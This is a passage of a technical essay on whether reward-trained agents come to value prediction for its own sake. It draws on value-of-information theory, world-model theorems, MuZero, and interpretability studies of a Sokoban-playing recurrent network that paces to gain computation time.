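# Whether learned prediction in reward-trained agents stays a tool or becomes a goal

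## What it means for an agent to value prediction

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Reward is a number that the training process uses to strengthen or weaken the agent's behavior. Engineers train game-playing programs, robots and large language models this way. An agent that earns reward for some task often also learns to predict its surroundings, because anticipating what comes next helps it choose better actions. Its predictions then have instrumental value, meaning that they are valuable only because they lead to something else the agent values. Prediction might also become a terminal drive, meaning that the agent would tend to pursue it by any available means, even when it leads to nothing else the agent values.

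### How a reinforcement learner works

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), an overview of the field, describes the basic loop. The agent receives an observation from its environment, updates an internal state and picks an action, and the environment returns a new observation and a reward. The rule that turns the internal state into an action is the policy. Training searches for a policy that maximizes total reward over time, usually discounting later rewards. At a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward of 1 after 15 steps counts for 0.86.

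Reward can be rare. A game may pay out only at the end, after hundreds of moves, so many agents also learn a value function, an estimate of the reward still to come from a given situation. One common way to learn it is temporal-difference learning, which corrects the estimate after every step:

V(s) ← V(s) + η [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here V(s) is the current estimate for situation s, r is the reward that just arrived, s′ is the situation that followed, γ is the discount factor and η scales each correction. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026) illustrates the rule with a mouse that hears a sound and then receives cheese, a reward of 1. The mouse expected nothing, so the term in brackets equals 1 and the value of the sound rises. After enough repetitions, the mouse expects cheese when it hears the sound. A value function is therefore already a prediction,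 though only of a single number.

Predicting the environment itself requires a model of it, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats as an optional part of a reinforcement learner. Model-based methods use such a model, while model-free methods search for a good policy directly by trial and error. A model-free agent therefore trains without being given a model of its environment or a planning procedure. Murphy notes that model-free methods may need a great many interactions before they find a good policy.

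Researchers disagree about how much a "world model" must contain. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, counts any learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, require an approximation, with bounded error, of the probability of each next state given the current state and the agent's action. A representation of only the environment's current state could meet Zhu's definition but not that of Richens and colleagues. A definition between the two is more useful for asking whether agents develop a drive to predict. In this sense, a world model is whatever inside an agent encodes how its environment will change, including in response to its actions.

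"Model-free" describes how an agent is trained, so the finished network may still contain a world model. Richens and colleagues point to growing evidence that model-free agents learn world models implicitly. They also prove that if an agent fully observes its environment and is competent at a sufficiently wide range of multi-step goals, an observer can recover a world model from its policy. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partially observed environments.

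### Computing a prediction and acting in order to predict

The theorem concerns what information can be recovered from an agent's choices. Richens and colleagues recover the model by giving the agent a series of either-or goals and recording which branch it pursues. A competent agent tends to choose the branch more likely to succeed, so its choices reveal the underlying probabilities. This doesn't show whether the agent would go out of its way to predict better. For example, a ball-catching robot may compute a landing point many times a second but never move its camera to get a clearer view.

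Moving the camera, running a test, or waiting to see which way something falls would each be an action taken in order to predict. The ability to predict does not automatically produce such behavior. Murphy observes that policies with a memory, which summarize past observations in a hidden state, typically do not plan to gather information, because they do not explicitly represent their own uncertainty. He adds that such behavior can arise through meta-learning, in which training across many tasks teaches the agent how to learn a new one.

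An agent can value prediction only in this second sense, because an agent shows that it values something by giving up something else for it. But an agent may also give something up for a prediction because the prediction will help it gain more later.

### Two doors and a window

In an invented example that illustrates the difference, an agent faces two doors. A token worth a reward of 1 is equally likely to be behind either door, and the other door has nothing behind it. The agent may open only one door. It may first look through a window that shows where the token is, but looking reduces its reward by 0.1.

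If the agent guesses, it earns 0.5 on average. If it looks, it always opens the right door and earns 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The value of information is the expected gain in reward from learning something before choosing. With *a* for the door the agent opens and *o* for what it sees through the window, that is

E over *o* of [max over *a* of E(r | a, o)] − max over *a* of E(r | a) = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5

before the cost of the look, and 0.4 after it.

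A model-free agent doesn't need to do this calculation. It tries guessing and looking many times, and its value function comes to assign about 1 to facing the doors when it knows where the token is and about 0.5 when it has to guess. Looking is then worth −0.1 + 1 = 0.9, which is more than 0.5, so the agent looks. Being informed now has its own stored value and may come to act as a secondary reward, which is something that reinforces behavior because the agent has learned that it predicts reward.

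"Valuing prediction" is also ambiguous because the drive could aim at accurate predictions, information gain or a predictable world. A small extension of the example shows how these differ. Suppose a second, adjacent room has ten doors, one token and a window that shows everything, and the agent also has a hammer and nails.

An agent that seeks accurate predictions looks through the window before any door opens. It has no preference between the rooms, because looking makes its forecast perfect in either one. An agent that seeks information gain chooses the ten-door room, where looking resolves log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of uncertainty instead of the one bit it resolves in the other room. An agent that seeks a predictable world nails the token down behind the left-hand door, and then no longer needs to look through the window.

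These aims can also serve one another. An agent that values accurate forecasts may nail a token in place if that takes less effort than checking where it is, since a fixed token is easy to forecast. An observer who sees only the nailing cannot tell which aim motivated it.

Designers sometimes reward exploration directly. Murphy describes an exploration bonus, an extra reward that is large when the agent has rarely tried an action in a given state. This is a kind of intrinsic reward, a reward signal for activities such as exploring or predicting rather than for doing the task. An agent with such a bonus may well explore even when exploring doesn't help with the task, because the bonus rewards it. An agent whose training reward covers only the token is a harder case.

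### Four explanations of one look

Suppose an agent of that harder kind has finished training and looks through the window every time. At least four explanations fit.

The agent may be using prediction as a tool, looking because it correctly expects looking to bring reward. If it expects this wrongly, prediction is a mistaken tool. This error may not show up in training. For example, the agent might have learned that windows are worth 0.5 wherever there are doors, which is true in this room but false in others. Looking may also be a habit, a response that a situation triggers even after its result is no longer useful. In that case, the agent looks when it sees the window, without comparing rewards.

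The last possibility is a terminal drive for information gain, one of the three aims. The agent adds a bonus *w*, say 0.2, to its expected reward if it resolves its uncertainty before opening a door. Without that condition, guessing would earn the bonus too, because opening a door also reveals where the token was.

In the training room, all four agents look, and each earns a reward of 0.9. Suppose the trainer instead gives a reward of 1 for opening either door, while looking still subtracts 0.1. The token still moves at random, so its location is as uncertain as before, but knowing it no longer increases the reward.

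| Explanation | In the training room | In the changed room |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 0.9 for looking against 0.5 for guessing: looks | 0.9 against 1: stops, once it knows of the change |
| Mistaken tool | Expects looking to pay, and here it does: looks | Looks until experience corrects its estimate |
| Habit | The window triggers the look | Looks until the response wears off |
| Terminal drive (*w* = 0.2) | 1.1 against 0.5: looks | 1.1 against 1: looks, even knowing that it loses reward |

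In the changed room, the well-informed tool stops looking and the other three agents keep looking, at least for a while, so telling those three apart takes further tests. In the training room, all four look. An agent looks whenever *v* + *w* is greater than *c*, where *v* is what the information is worth and *c* is what the agent gives up by looking. With *v* at 0.5 and *c* at 0.1, even an agent with a mild distaste for finding things out (a slightly negative *w*) would look. However long an observer watches the agent in that room, the observer can conclude only that *w* is above −0.4.

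### Why "terminal" is a claim about what would happen otherwise

Philosophers distinguished intrinsic from extrinsic value long before there were agents to train. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) introduces the distinction by asking why it is good to help people in need. One answer is that it is good that their needs be satisfied, and that may be good because it pleases them. The chain of answers has to stop at something that "just is" good, from which everything earlier in the chain derives its goodness. In 1903, G. E. Moore proposed finding this stopping point by imagining a thing existing in complete isolation and asking whether its existence would still be good.

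Moore asked what is good, but the question here is what an agent pursues. Korsgaard (2012), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, warns against confusing the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness with the distinction between ends and means. Only the second distinction matters here. An agent could treat prediction as an end without prediction being good in any deeper sense, just as a collector can pursue bottle caps.

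With that adjustment, Moore's test applies to prediction. We check whether the agent still pursues prediction when it leads to nothing else. Calling a drive terminal is a claim about what the agent would do in that case, which may never have come up in training. Like calling a glass fragile, it describes a disposition, so it can be true of an agent that has only encountered situations where prediction was useful.

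An agent can value prediction to different degrees, measured by *w*. When the information is useless, the agent looks only if *w* exceeds the reward it must give up to look. Suppose it must give up 0.1. At *w* = 0.2 it looks. At *w* = 0.05 it declines, and an observer would take its prediction for a pure tool, although it would have given up 0.04. The strength of the drive is the most reward the agent will give up for a useless prediction. The drive may also vary by place, such as being strong near doors and windows and absent elsewhere. In the training room, the agent values the same look for both reasons, with 0.5 of the value coming from the token and 0.2 from the knowledge itself.

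Writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend, often use "terminal" more strictly. *Terminal Value*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum last edited in 2014, generally reserves the word for the top level of a system's hierarchy of goals. Under this definition, a chess program that maximizes the value of its pieces three turns ahead is pursuing an instrumental value, because the pieces are a means to winning. The entry also says that the concept does not usefully apply to every AI, and that nobody knows whether people have terminal values clearly separate from their instrumental ones. A trained network may have no clear hierarchy of goals to inspect, which is a reason to prefer the graded, behavioral sense.

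That entry also lists curiosity among the human values that began as means to genetic fitness and became ends in themselves. The precedent is suggestive but not a close match, because evolution could reshape an animal's reward system over many generations and give curiosity its own signal, while an agent rewarded only for the token has no such signal.

Another disagreement is over whether *w* has to be something inside the agent. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, an essay on motivation in brains and machines, treats desires as working parts of an agent's cognition and sets aside the view that an agent merely acts as if it had them. On the essay's account, a prediction drive requires a mechanism in the network that does the weighting. On the behavioral view, the agent only has to choose, across many situations, as if it had such a mechanism. An agent could meet the behavioral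 definition without having the mechanism, because a large enough set of separate habits might imitate a drive in every environment anyone has thought to build.

### What reward might correspond to in an agent's own motives

De Font-Reaulx separates two roles of reward. Reward supplies an update signal, which changes the learner, and it is also supposed to be the optimization target, which the learner tries to obtain. Standard theory gives both roles to the same number. The argument that an agent trained to maximize reward must want reward, and everything else, including prediction, only as a means to it, fails to distinguish these roles. De Font-Reaulx, whose main subject is natural agents such as people and animals, doubts that one thing plays both roles in them, and he compares three accounts of what reward is.

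Nativism identifies reward with innate signals from things like food, sex and injury. Anything else an animal pursues has value only as a means to those signals. If an artificial agent worked this way, with its training reward in place of the innate signals, its predictions could only be tools, even if it seemed attached to them. De Font-Reaulx objects that this view implies that science and love are only instruments, and that the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that produces the signal.

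On the goal-based view, reward is the satisfaction of goals that the agent has acquired and now holds for their own sake, such as proving a theorem or seeing one's children flourish. Prediction could easily be one of these goals. However, the view has difficulty explaining where such goals come from. If agents acquire them by learning, that learning already needed a target, which the goals were supposed to provide.

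De Font-Reaulx proposes evidentialism, the view that a reward signal is evidence about a hidden quantity he calls basic value, roughly as light on the retina is evidence of how far away an object is. The agent aims at basic value and uses the signal only to estimate it. He concludes that "nothing has terminal or instrumental value full stop," because every motive is an estimate of the same quantity and stays open to revision.

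If he is right, a mistaken tool becomes harder to distinguish from a terminal drive. On his account, an agent that keeps looking through a useless window has a high estimate of the value of looking, and the practical issue is how much contrary evidence it takes to lower that estimate. An agent that stopped after ten unrewarded rounds would resemble the mistaken tool, but an error of estimation would explain very little about an agent that was still looking after ten thousand.

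It is unclear how well any of these accounts fits an artificial network, but the door example shows the difference between the two jobs. The reward for finding the token strengthened whatever led up to it, including looking through the window, knowing where the token was, and opening the right door. If a designer then switches the reward off and leaves the policy running, the agent will still walk up to the window. Its goal at that point depends on what training left in the network.

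## What learned predictions do inside reward-trained networks

A network trained only on reward can learn to make predictions, even when nothing in its training compares them with what happens next. The reward affects how much of the world these predictions cover. Researchers have also traced how predictions determine an agent's moves in networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban. One of these networks gives up reward for more time to improve its plan, which looks a lot like acting for the sake of prediction.

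### A world model that learns only from reward

Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019), in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, pushed agents to predict by hiding most of their observations. At each step, the agent receives the real observation with a fixed probability. Otherwise, it receives one that a second network generates from the previous observation and action. The agent isn't told which observations are real. Freeman and colleagues trained both networks together to earn reward and never corrected the second one for a wrong prediction.

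In one task, agents had to move a cart to swing a hanging pole upright and keep it balanced. They succeeded when they saw only one frame in ten, and about half the time when they saw one in twenty. To test whether the second network had learned how the pole moves, the researchers trained new policies entirely inside its simulation and then ran them on the real task. Some could swing the pole up and balance it briefly. Agents that saw most of the real frames produced no useful model, because they could do the task without one.

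Even the useful models were wrong in places. In one model's simulated world, the pole came to rest at a tilt. Freeman and colleagues explain that the model learned only the hard part of the task, swinging the pole up, because balancing a nearly upright pole is easy and needs only an occasional real observation. In another task, where the agent collected apples and avoided fires on a grid, a typical model reliably predicted what the agent would see after moving down or right, but not after moving up or left.

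The accuracy of these models therefore depends on what affects reward. Value equivalence formalizes this idea by requiring a model to be right only about those things. But the experiment doesn't show whether an agent would seek better predictions, because the agent couldn't look more often than the researchers allowed.

### When an agent must have a world model

The cart-pole agent has one task, so its model can be wrong about a great deal. The model of an agent that can pursue many goals must be more accurate, and a theorem by Richens and colleagues bounds its error.

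The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of what follows each action never change. The agent observes the full state and follows a deterministic policy. It receives a goal, which is a sequence of up to *n* subgoals or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. Its policy then determines an estimate P̂ of the probability P of each transition, with

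|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For a transition that happens half the time, an agent with a failure rate δ of 0.1 yields an estimate within about 0.11 of the true probability when the goal length *n* is 50, and within about 0.03 when *n* is 500. Longer goals can make up for a high failure rate, so an agent with δ at 0.9 and *n* at 5,000 also yields an estimate within about 0.03.

An invented example shows why longer goals reveal more. Suppose an agent bets on whether a bent coin will land heads more than 20 times in 50 flips. A competent agent picks the likelier outcome. An observer who varies the threshold of 20 can estimate the coin's bias from the point at which the agent switches its bet, and more flips make the estimate more precise.

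The bound is loose for rare events. For an agent with δ = 0.1 and *n* = 50, the estimate for a transition with a probability of 0.01 can be off by about 0.02, twice the probability itself, so the agent need not have learned that the event is possible. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no world model if its goals must come true immediately after its first action. The behavior of even a perfect agent of this kind gives no information about the transition probabilities.

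The theorem requires competence on every goal, which real agents rarely have. Richens and colleagues tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and at every depth the agents failed completely at some goals. The models recovered from these agents were still accurate on average, and their error shrank in proportion to 1/√n, as the theorem's bound does.

Richens and colleagues caution that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The proof does not depend on an agent's motives, so it applies equally to an agent that treats prediction only as a tool and to one with a drive to predict. The proof does not cover an agent that learned a single task, so researchers have to look inside such an agent to find out whether it predicts.

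### A Sokoban player with no planning procedure

In Sokoban, a player walks around a small walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so a single bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Predicting where a sequence of pushes will lead is therefore valuable.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network on Sokoban without giving it the rules or a search procedure. Their architecture, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), has a memory laid out like the board, with a column of numbers for each square. The most studied version has three layers, each with 32 numbers per square. Before every move, it runs through all three layers three times, and each run is called a tick. At every update, small filters called kernels combine the numbers on a square with those on neighboring squares. The network outputs a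 move and a value estimate, but it is never trained to predict the next board.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behavior. They expected a planner to handle new layouts, learn from few examples and make good use of extra time. After a billion training steps, the DRC solved 99% of new levels from the easiest set, compared with 84% for an earlier agent whose design included simulated look-ahead. On harder levels, they made trained agents stand still for up to ten steps before the first move, and the share of levels solved rose by about 5%. The board did not change during the wait, so the improvement came from extra computation.

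A large collection of rules of thumb might produce the same behavior, so in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside a DRC. They counted an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

### Finding the plan and changing it

Bush and colleagues guessed that the network would store its plan square by square. For each square, they asked from which direction the agent would next step onto it, and in which direction the agent would next push a box off it. Each question has five possible answers: up, down, left, right and never.

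The researchers looked for these answers with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read a property from a network's internal activity. Each of the main probes used only the 32 numbers for one square in one layer. These probes predicted the agent's later behavior far better than probes that read the board directly, which suggests the network had already computed the answers. Probes that also read the eight surrounding squares did only slightly better, so the network seems to store each answer at the square it concerns.

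When the researchers drew the answers on the board as arrows, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from tick to tick, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and several often grew at once. In some levels, the network first formed a short route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, the arrows came to match its later moves more closely.

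A probe can pick up information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the plan to see whether the agent's behavior would change with it. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The agent normally took the short route. They then edited the network's memory, adding the probe's pattern for "never" along the short route and its pattern for the required direction at the start of the long route. They counted a success only when the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made the same edits with random patterns, and the results varied widely.

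| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe's patterns | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random patterns | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe's patterns | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random patterns | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

These predictions therefore steer the agent, even toward a route that earns less. They also appear during training when planning-like behavior does. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. Copies whose plans the probes could read more accurately solved more additional levels when given extra time to compute.

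In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues ran a similar test with their own DRC, using difficult standard levels instead of simple handmade ones. Their probe could predict more than 90% of box pushes 50 steps ahead. Editing the predicted direction of a box changed the agent's move as intended 49.3% of the time. Many of the failed edits called for pushes that would have led to an obvious dead end. The figure rose to 82.5% when these were excluded and an edit counted as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked. Even by this more generous measure, edits to the agent's own predicted path worked only 20.7% of the time, so the planned paths of the boxes seem to matter most.

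These arrows forecast what the agent itself will do, and they come true partly because the agent acts on them. A high probe score therefore reflects how settled the plan is as well as how well the network has learned how Sokoban works. An agent could make such forecasts accurate by sticking to a bad plan.

### How the network builds, compares and drops plans

Probes show that a plan exists but not how the network makes it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism from the network's weights. The three layers have 96 channels in total, each holding one number for every square of the board. The researchers labeled 59 of them path channels. Most of these represent one direction of movement, and a high value on a square means the box or agent there will move that way. Others combine several directions.

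To test the labels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what a channel had stored from earlier steps and let the network recompute it from the current board. Doing this to all 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference was not just due to the number of channels.

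The network starts a plan by activating path channels next to boxes, targets and the agent. Plan-extension kernels then lengthen the plan. For example, if the "push right" channel is active on a box's square, a kernel activates the same channel one square to the right, where the push would move the box. Other kernels extend routes backward from targets or turn corners by activating a channel for a different direction. The kernels for straight lines are stronger, so the network tends to turn only when it can't continue straight.

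The kernels therefore encode where a box ends up after a push, which is part of a transition model, a model of how the environment changes. Negative values at walls and other obstacles are another part, since they stop routes that would require impossible moves. Taufeeque and colleagues claim only that the network has some parts of a transition model. It has no separate simulator that produces complete future boards.

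The same kernels remove bad routes. When a route runs into an obstacle, negative value spreads back along the route and weakens it, so an alternative can grow. If two good routes leave the same square in different directions, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger one stays active. In a level with two equally good routes, a slight initial advantage decided the choice within two steps. Cutting the connections between the two channels left both routes active. Separate long-term channels store pushes planned for later, so two boxes can cross the same square at different times without their plans interfering.

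In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network compares the values of competing plans, though they had low confidence in this finding. The circuit does make a kind of comparison, which their probes missed. The strength of a path channel works somewhat like a value function, because targets raise it, obstacles lower it, and the network takes the strongest route. However, it does not reflect the penalty for each step. The network usually takes short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner and so are selected before longer ones are complete. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

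They conclude that the network pursues an objective through its own internal search, and that objective, as far as they describe it, concerns boxes and targets. None of the components they identified favors a route because it is easier to predict or would teach the network something. However, they could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels, and they were not looking for such a preference, which would require a separate analysis.

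The main findings held in four other networks that the team trained separately, but all had the same architecture, with a memory shaped like the board, which is well suited to a board game. Guez and colleagues found that a simpler recurrent network without this layout did not improve with extra time. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a different kind of network on Sokoban and in a DRC that plays a version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

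### Pacing to gain time

The predictions described so far help the agent choose its next push. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the agent sometimes walks in a circle and returns to the same square without touching a box, which they call pacing. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, ten times the penalty that Guez and colleagues used, and the walk makes no progress on the puzzle. It also gives the agent no new information, because the agent can see the whole board from the start. But each step gives the network three more ticks of computation, so pacing appears to serve the predictions.

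The researchers collected 13,702 such cycles on medium-difficulty levels. Most began within the first five steps of a level, when the plan is least developed and a mistake can ruin the attempt. On hard levels, they compared steps inside cycles with the same steps in other episodes. The plan's accuracy score was 51% when a cycle began, against 68% at the matching steps. It rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles, compared with 0.60 elsewhere. The two distributions overlapped, so some cycles may have been accidental.

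If the agent walks in cycles to gain time, it should do so less when it already has enough time. When researchers made it stand still for six steps at the start, about 75% of the early cycles disappeared. They also tried stopping the agent just before a cycle and holding it still for as many steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the same path it had taken after the cycle for at least 30 steps.

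They also retrained the network with the option of standing still, at penalties from 0.05 to 0.1. The lower the penalty, the more often the agent stood still instead of walking. The total number of steps it spent in cycles, including steps standing still, stayed roughly the same, so the agent apparently needed the time rather than the movement.

Pacing is like looking through the window in the two-door example, except that the agent gains computation instead of an observation. It gives up reward in return for a better plan. An observer who saw only this exchange might think the agent wants the better plan for its own sake.

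But the training reward is enough to explain the pacing. The shortest cycle, one step away and one step back, reduces the reward by 0.2. Finishing a level adds 10, so the cycle increases expected reward if it raises the chance of finishing by more than two percentage points. Training only has to strengthen pacing in situations where it tended to lead to more reward.

The experiments are also evidence against the simplest kind of habit, in which seeing the opening position is enough to trigger pacing. The agent kept seeing that position while the board was frozen, so such a habit should still have made it pace afterward. Its pacing seems to depend on how far its plan has developed, although a habit could also respond to an internal cue such as an unfinished plan.

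A drive for accurate plans is harder to rule out. An agent with such a drive would also pace while its plan was poor, stop once the plan was good, and stand still instead of walking if that lost less reward. Instrumental use is the better explanation because it accounts for the same behavior without adding a drive. As with the look through the window, giving up reward to improve a plan is not evidence of a drive when the better plan earns that reward back.

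Even after it has made a level unsolvable, when a better plan is no longer useful, the agent often walks in circles until time runs out. But this version of the agent cannot stand still, and every move reduces its reward by 0.1 wherever it leads. With nothing left to win, the agent gives up no reward by circling rather than moving elsewhere, so this behavior is not evidence that it would give up reward for prediction.

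## Arguments that prediction stays a tool

The Sokoban agent that paced to gain time gave up reward for a better plan, and its training reward was enough to explain why. The argument that prediction stays a tool applies the same explanation to reward-trained agents in general. An ideal decision-maker seeks information without valuing it for its own sake. Training improves predictions only where they affect reward, and an agent that predicts more than it needs to loses reward. This last claim is the weakest part of the argument, because an agent that values prediction for its own sake loses no reward if this never changes its decisions.

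### Why an ideal agent needs no taste for information

In 1957, the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer to act on a probability that takes more evidence into account. I. J. Good answered in 1967 by proving that an agent that maximizes expected utility never expects to do worse by making a free observation before it chooses. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and traces similar arguments to Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson and Leonard Savage.

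The proof is short enough to follow with the two doors. For each door *a* and each thing *o* that the agent might see through the window, let f(a, o) be the probability of seeing *o* multiplied by the expected reward for then opening *a*. Good's result is that

Σ over *o* of [max over *a* of f(a, o)] ≥ max over *a* of [Σ over *o* of f(a, o)]

The left side is the expected reward of an agent that looks first and picks the best door for each observation, and the right side is the expected reward of an agent that must pick one door in advance. The informed agent could always ignore what it saw and open that same door, so it can't expect less, and an observation has value only if it might change which act is best. In the original room, f is 0.5 when the door matches the observation and 0 otherwise, so the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.5. If both doors give the reward, f is 0.5 in every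 case and both sides equal 1.

Looking for information usually reduces an agent's reward by some amount *c*. The agent looks when *v* + *w* exceeds *c*, where *v* is the reward the information would bring in and *w* is any value the agent places on information for its own sake. A positive *w* changes the decision only when *c* lies between *v* and *v* + *w*, and the agent then loses *c* − *v* by looking. A negative *w* makes the agent skip some looks where *v* exceeds *c*. An agent that calculates *v* correctly therefore does best when *w* is zero.

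*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) lists the conditions on which Good's theorem depends. Making the observation must not itself leave the agent worse off. The agent's acts must not alter the probabilities of the states it is uncertain about, and the agent must later carry out the plans it now prefers. Its probabilities must sum to 1 and still add up properly over infinitely many possibilities. The result can also fail if other people react to the agent's looking. If whoever hid the token takes it away on seeing the agent at the window, the agent would do better to guess without looking.

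The theorem can also fail when an agent can't ignore the evidence. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) considers agents that hold a set of probabilities and judge each option by its worst expected result within that set. Free information can have negative value for these agents, but only if they have to act on it.

Ahmed and Salow argue in *Don't Look Now* that Good's theorem may be false and that the better advice is to make your act depend on the answer to a question. On their view, looking is rational only when it lets you do this. Suppose the agent could send a machine to open whichever door has the token behind it. The agent would then get its reward of 1 without learning anything, and if it used prediction purely as a tool, it would have no reason to give up any reward to look as well.

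None of these exceptions is a reason to give an agent a preference for information itself. Where the theorem fails, information is worth less than the theorem implies, so a bonus for acquiring it would make the problem worse.

### Planning over beliefs

Good's agent makes one observation and one choice. Most agents face a sequence of choices in which a single action may both change the world and reveal something about it. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, describe how an ideal agent handles this. It keeps a belief state, *b*, which assigns a probability to every possible state of the world. After action *a* and observation *o*, it updates the belief by

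b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) · Σ over *s* of P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

and then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. The agent plans over these beliefs as if they were places it could move between. The reward for taking action *a* with belief *b* is Σ b(s)R(s, a), the average of the ordinary rewards R(s, a) weighted by the belief.

Kaelbling and colleagues calculate the agent's reward as an average over the states it might be in, weighted by how likely it believes each one is. They acknowledge that this appears to reward the agent for merely believing that it is in a good state. But the agent updates its beliefs from a correct model, so the average is the reward it can really expect. The formula has no term that rewards certainty, and the same calculation covers both acting and gathering information.

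An example of the method has two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a reward of 10. Opening the tiger's door costs 100. Listening costs 1 and gives the correct side 85% of the time. At even odds, opening a door is worth −45 on average. If the agent hears the tiger once on the left, opening the right-hand door is still worth −6.5. Hearing it there a second time raises the agent's confidence to 97% and that value to about 6.7. Over a long run, the best policy is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. If listening is only 65% accurate, the required difference rises to five.

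Rewards and penalties alone can make this agent look strangely attached to information. When only two moves remain, an agent that is already 97% sure where the tiger is should still listen before opening a door. Listening first is worth about 6.6. Opening a door at once resets the puzzle and moves the tiger at random, so the best last move is to listen, and the two moves together are worth about 5.7.

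In the token room, if *b* is the probability that the token is on the left, choosing the likelier door without looking has an expected reward of max(*b*, 1 − *b*). Certainty is therefore worth more than doubt, as the model-free agent learned by practice. When the agent gets the reward whichever door it chooses, the expected reward is 1 for every *b*, so certainty adds nothing.

Exact planning over beliefs quickly becomes impractical, and a limited agent that estimates *v* badly might gain from a bonus that an ideal agent would not need. The argument also covers only what agents need, and training might give even an ideal agent something it doesn't need.

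### What training requires a predictor to get right

The cart-pole agents of Freeman and colleagues learned a useful model whose errors lay where they mattered little. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact account of which errors a model can afford. They start from the Bellman update, which replaces the value of a situation with the expected next reward plus the discounted value of what follows:

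(T_π v)(s) = E[r + γv(s′)], when the agent follows policy π

Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they produce the same update for every policy and value function in those sets. An agent that plans only with those policies and functions will plan the same way with either model.

Suppose a lamp in the token room flickers at random and has no effect on the doors. A model that omits the lamp is value equivalent to the true model, as long as every value function in the set gives the same value whether the lamp is on or off. Putting the token on the wrong side would make a model no longer value equivalent.

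Fewer models qualify as the sets of policies and value functions grow. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, a transition model has 1,900 free dimensions. Grimm and colleagues prove a bound under which five independent policies and ten independent value functions leave at most 1,000 of those dimensions free. With the same policies and twenty independent value functions, none remain free, and only the true model qualifies. This agrees with Richens and colleagues' theorem that an agent competent at more demanding goals must encode a more accurate model.

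Grimm and colleagues also tested whether specialized models lead to better policies. They collected data from random behavior and fitted models of limited capacity, some to match the observed transitions as closely as possible and others to satisfy value equivalence. They then learned a policy from each model and ran it in the real environment. The value-equivalent models led to better policies on simple navigation, catching and pole-balancing tasks, especially when capacity was tightest. A network with limited capacity can therefore lose reward by modeling details that don't affect reward. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) develops a later version of the principle that considers only functions that give the true long-run value of some policy.

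MuZero, a DeepMind program that mastered Go, chess and Atari video games, is the best-known system of this type. It plans with a learned model, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the model's transitions have no training target of their own. Training compares only the model's predictions of reward, value and policy with the agent's experience and search results.

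In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 80 agents on Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and the Atari game Breakout, and examined the models the agents learned. The models predicted the reward from the agent's own behavior almost perfectly over short stretches, and less well over longer ones. They were less accurate for sequences of actions that the agent was unlikely to take. MuZero normally uses its learned policy to steer its search toward promising actions. When He and colleagues removed this guidance, planning with the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout.

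This is good evidence that reward shapes what a predictor covers, but weaker evidence about what an agent values. MuZero is not a model-free agent, because its designers supplied its planning procedure, and He and colleagues did not let their agents give up reward for better predictions. The value equivalence principle also takes the set of value functions as given. If an agent had come to value knowing whether the lamp was lit, a function that depended on that knowledge would belong in the set, and a model that omitted the lamp would no longer be good enough. The principle defines what a model must get right given what the agent values, so it can't settle whether the agent values prediction.

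### What surplus prediction costs

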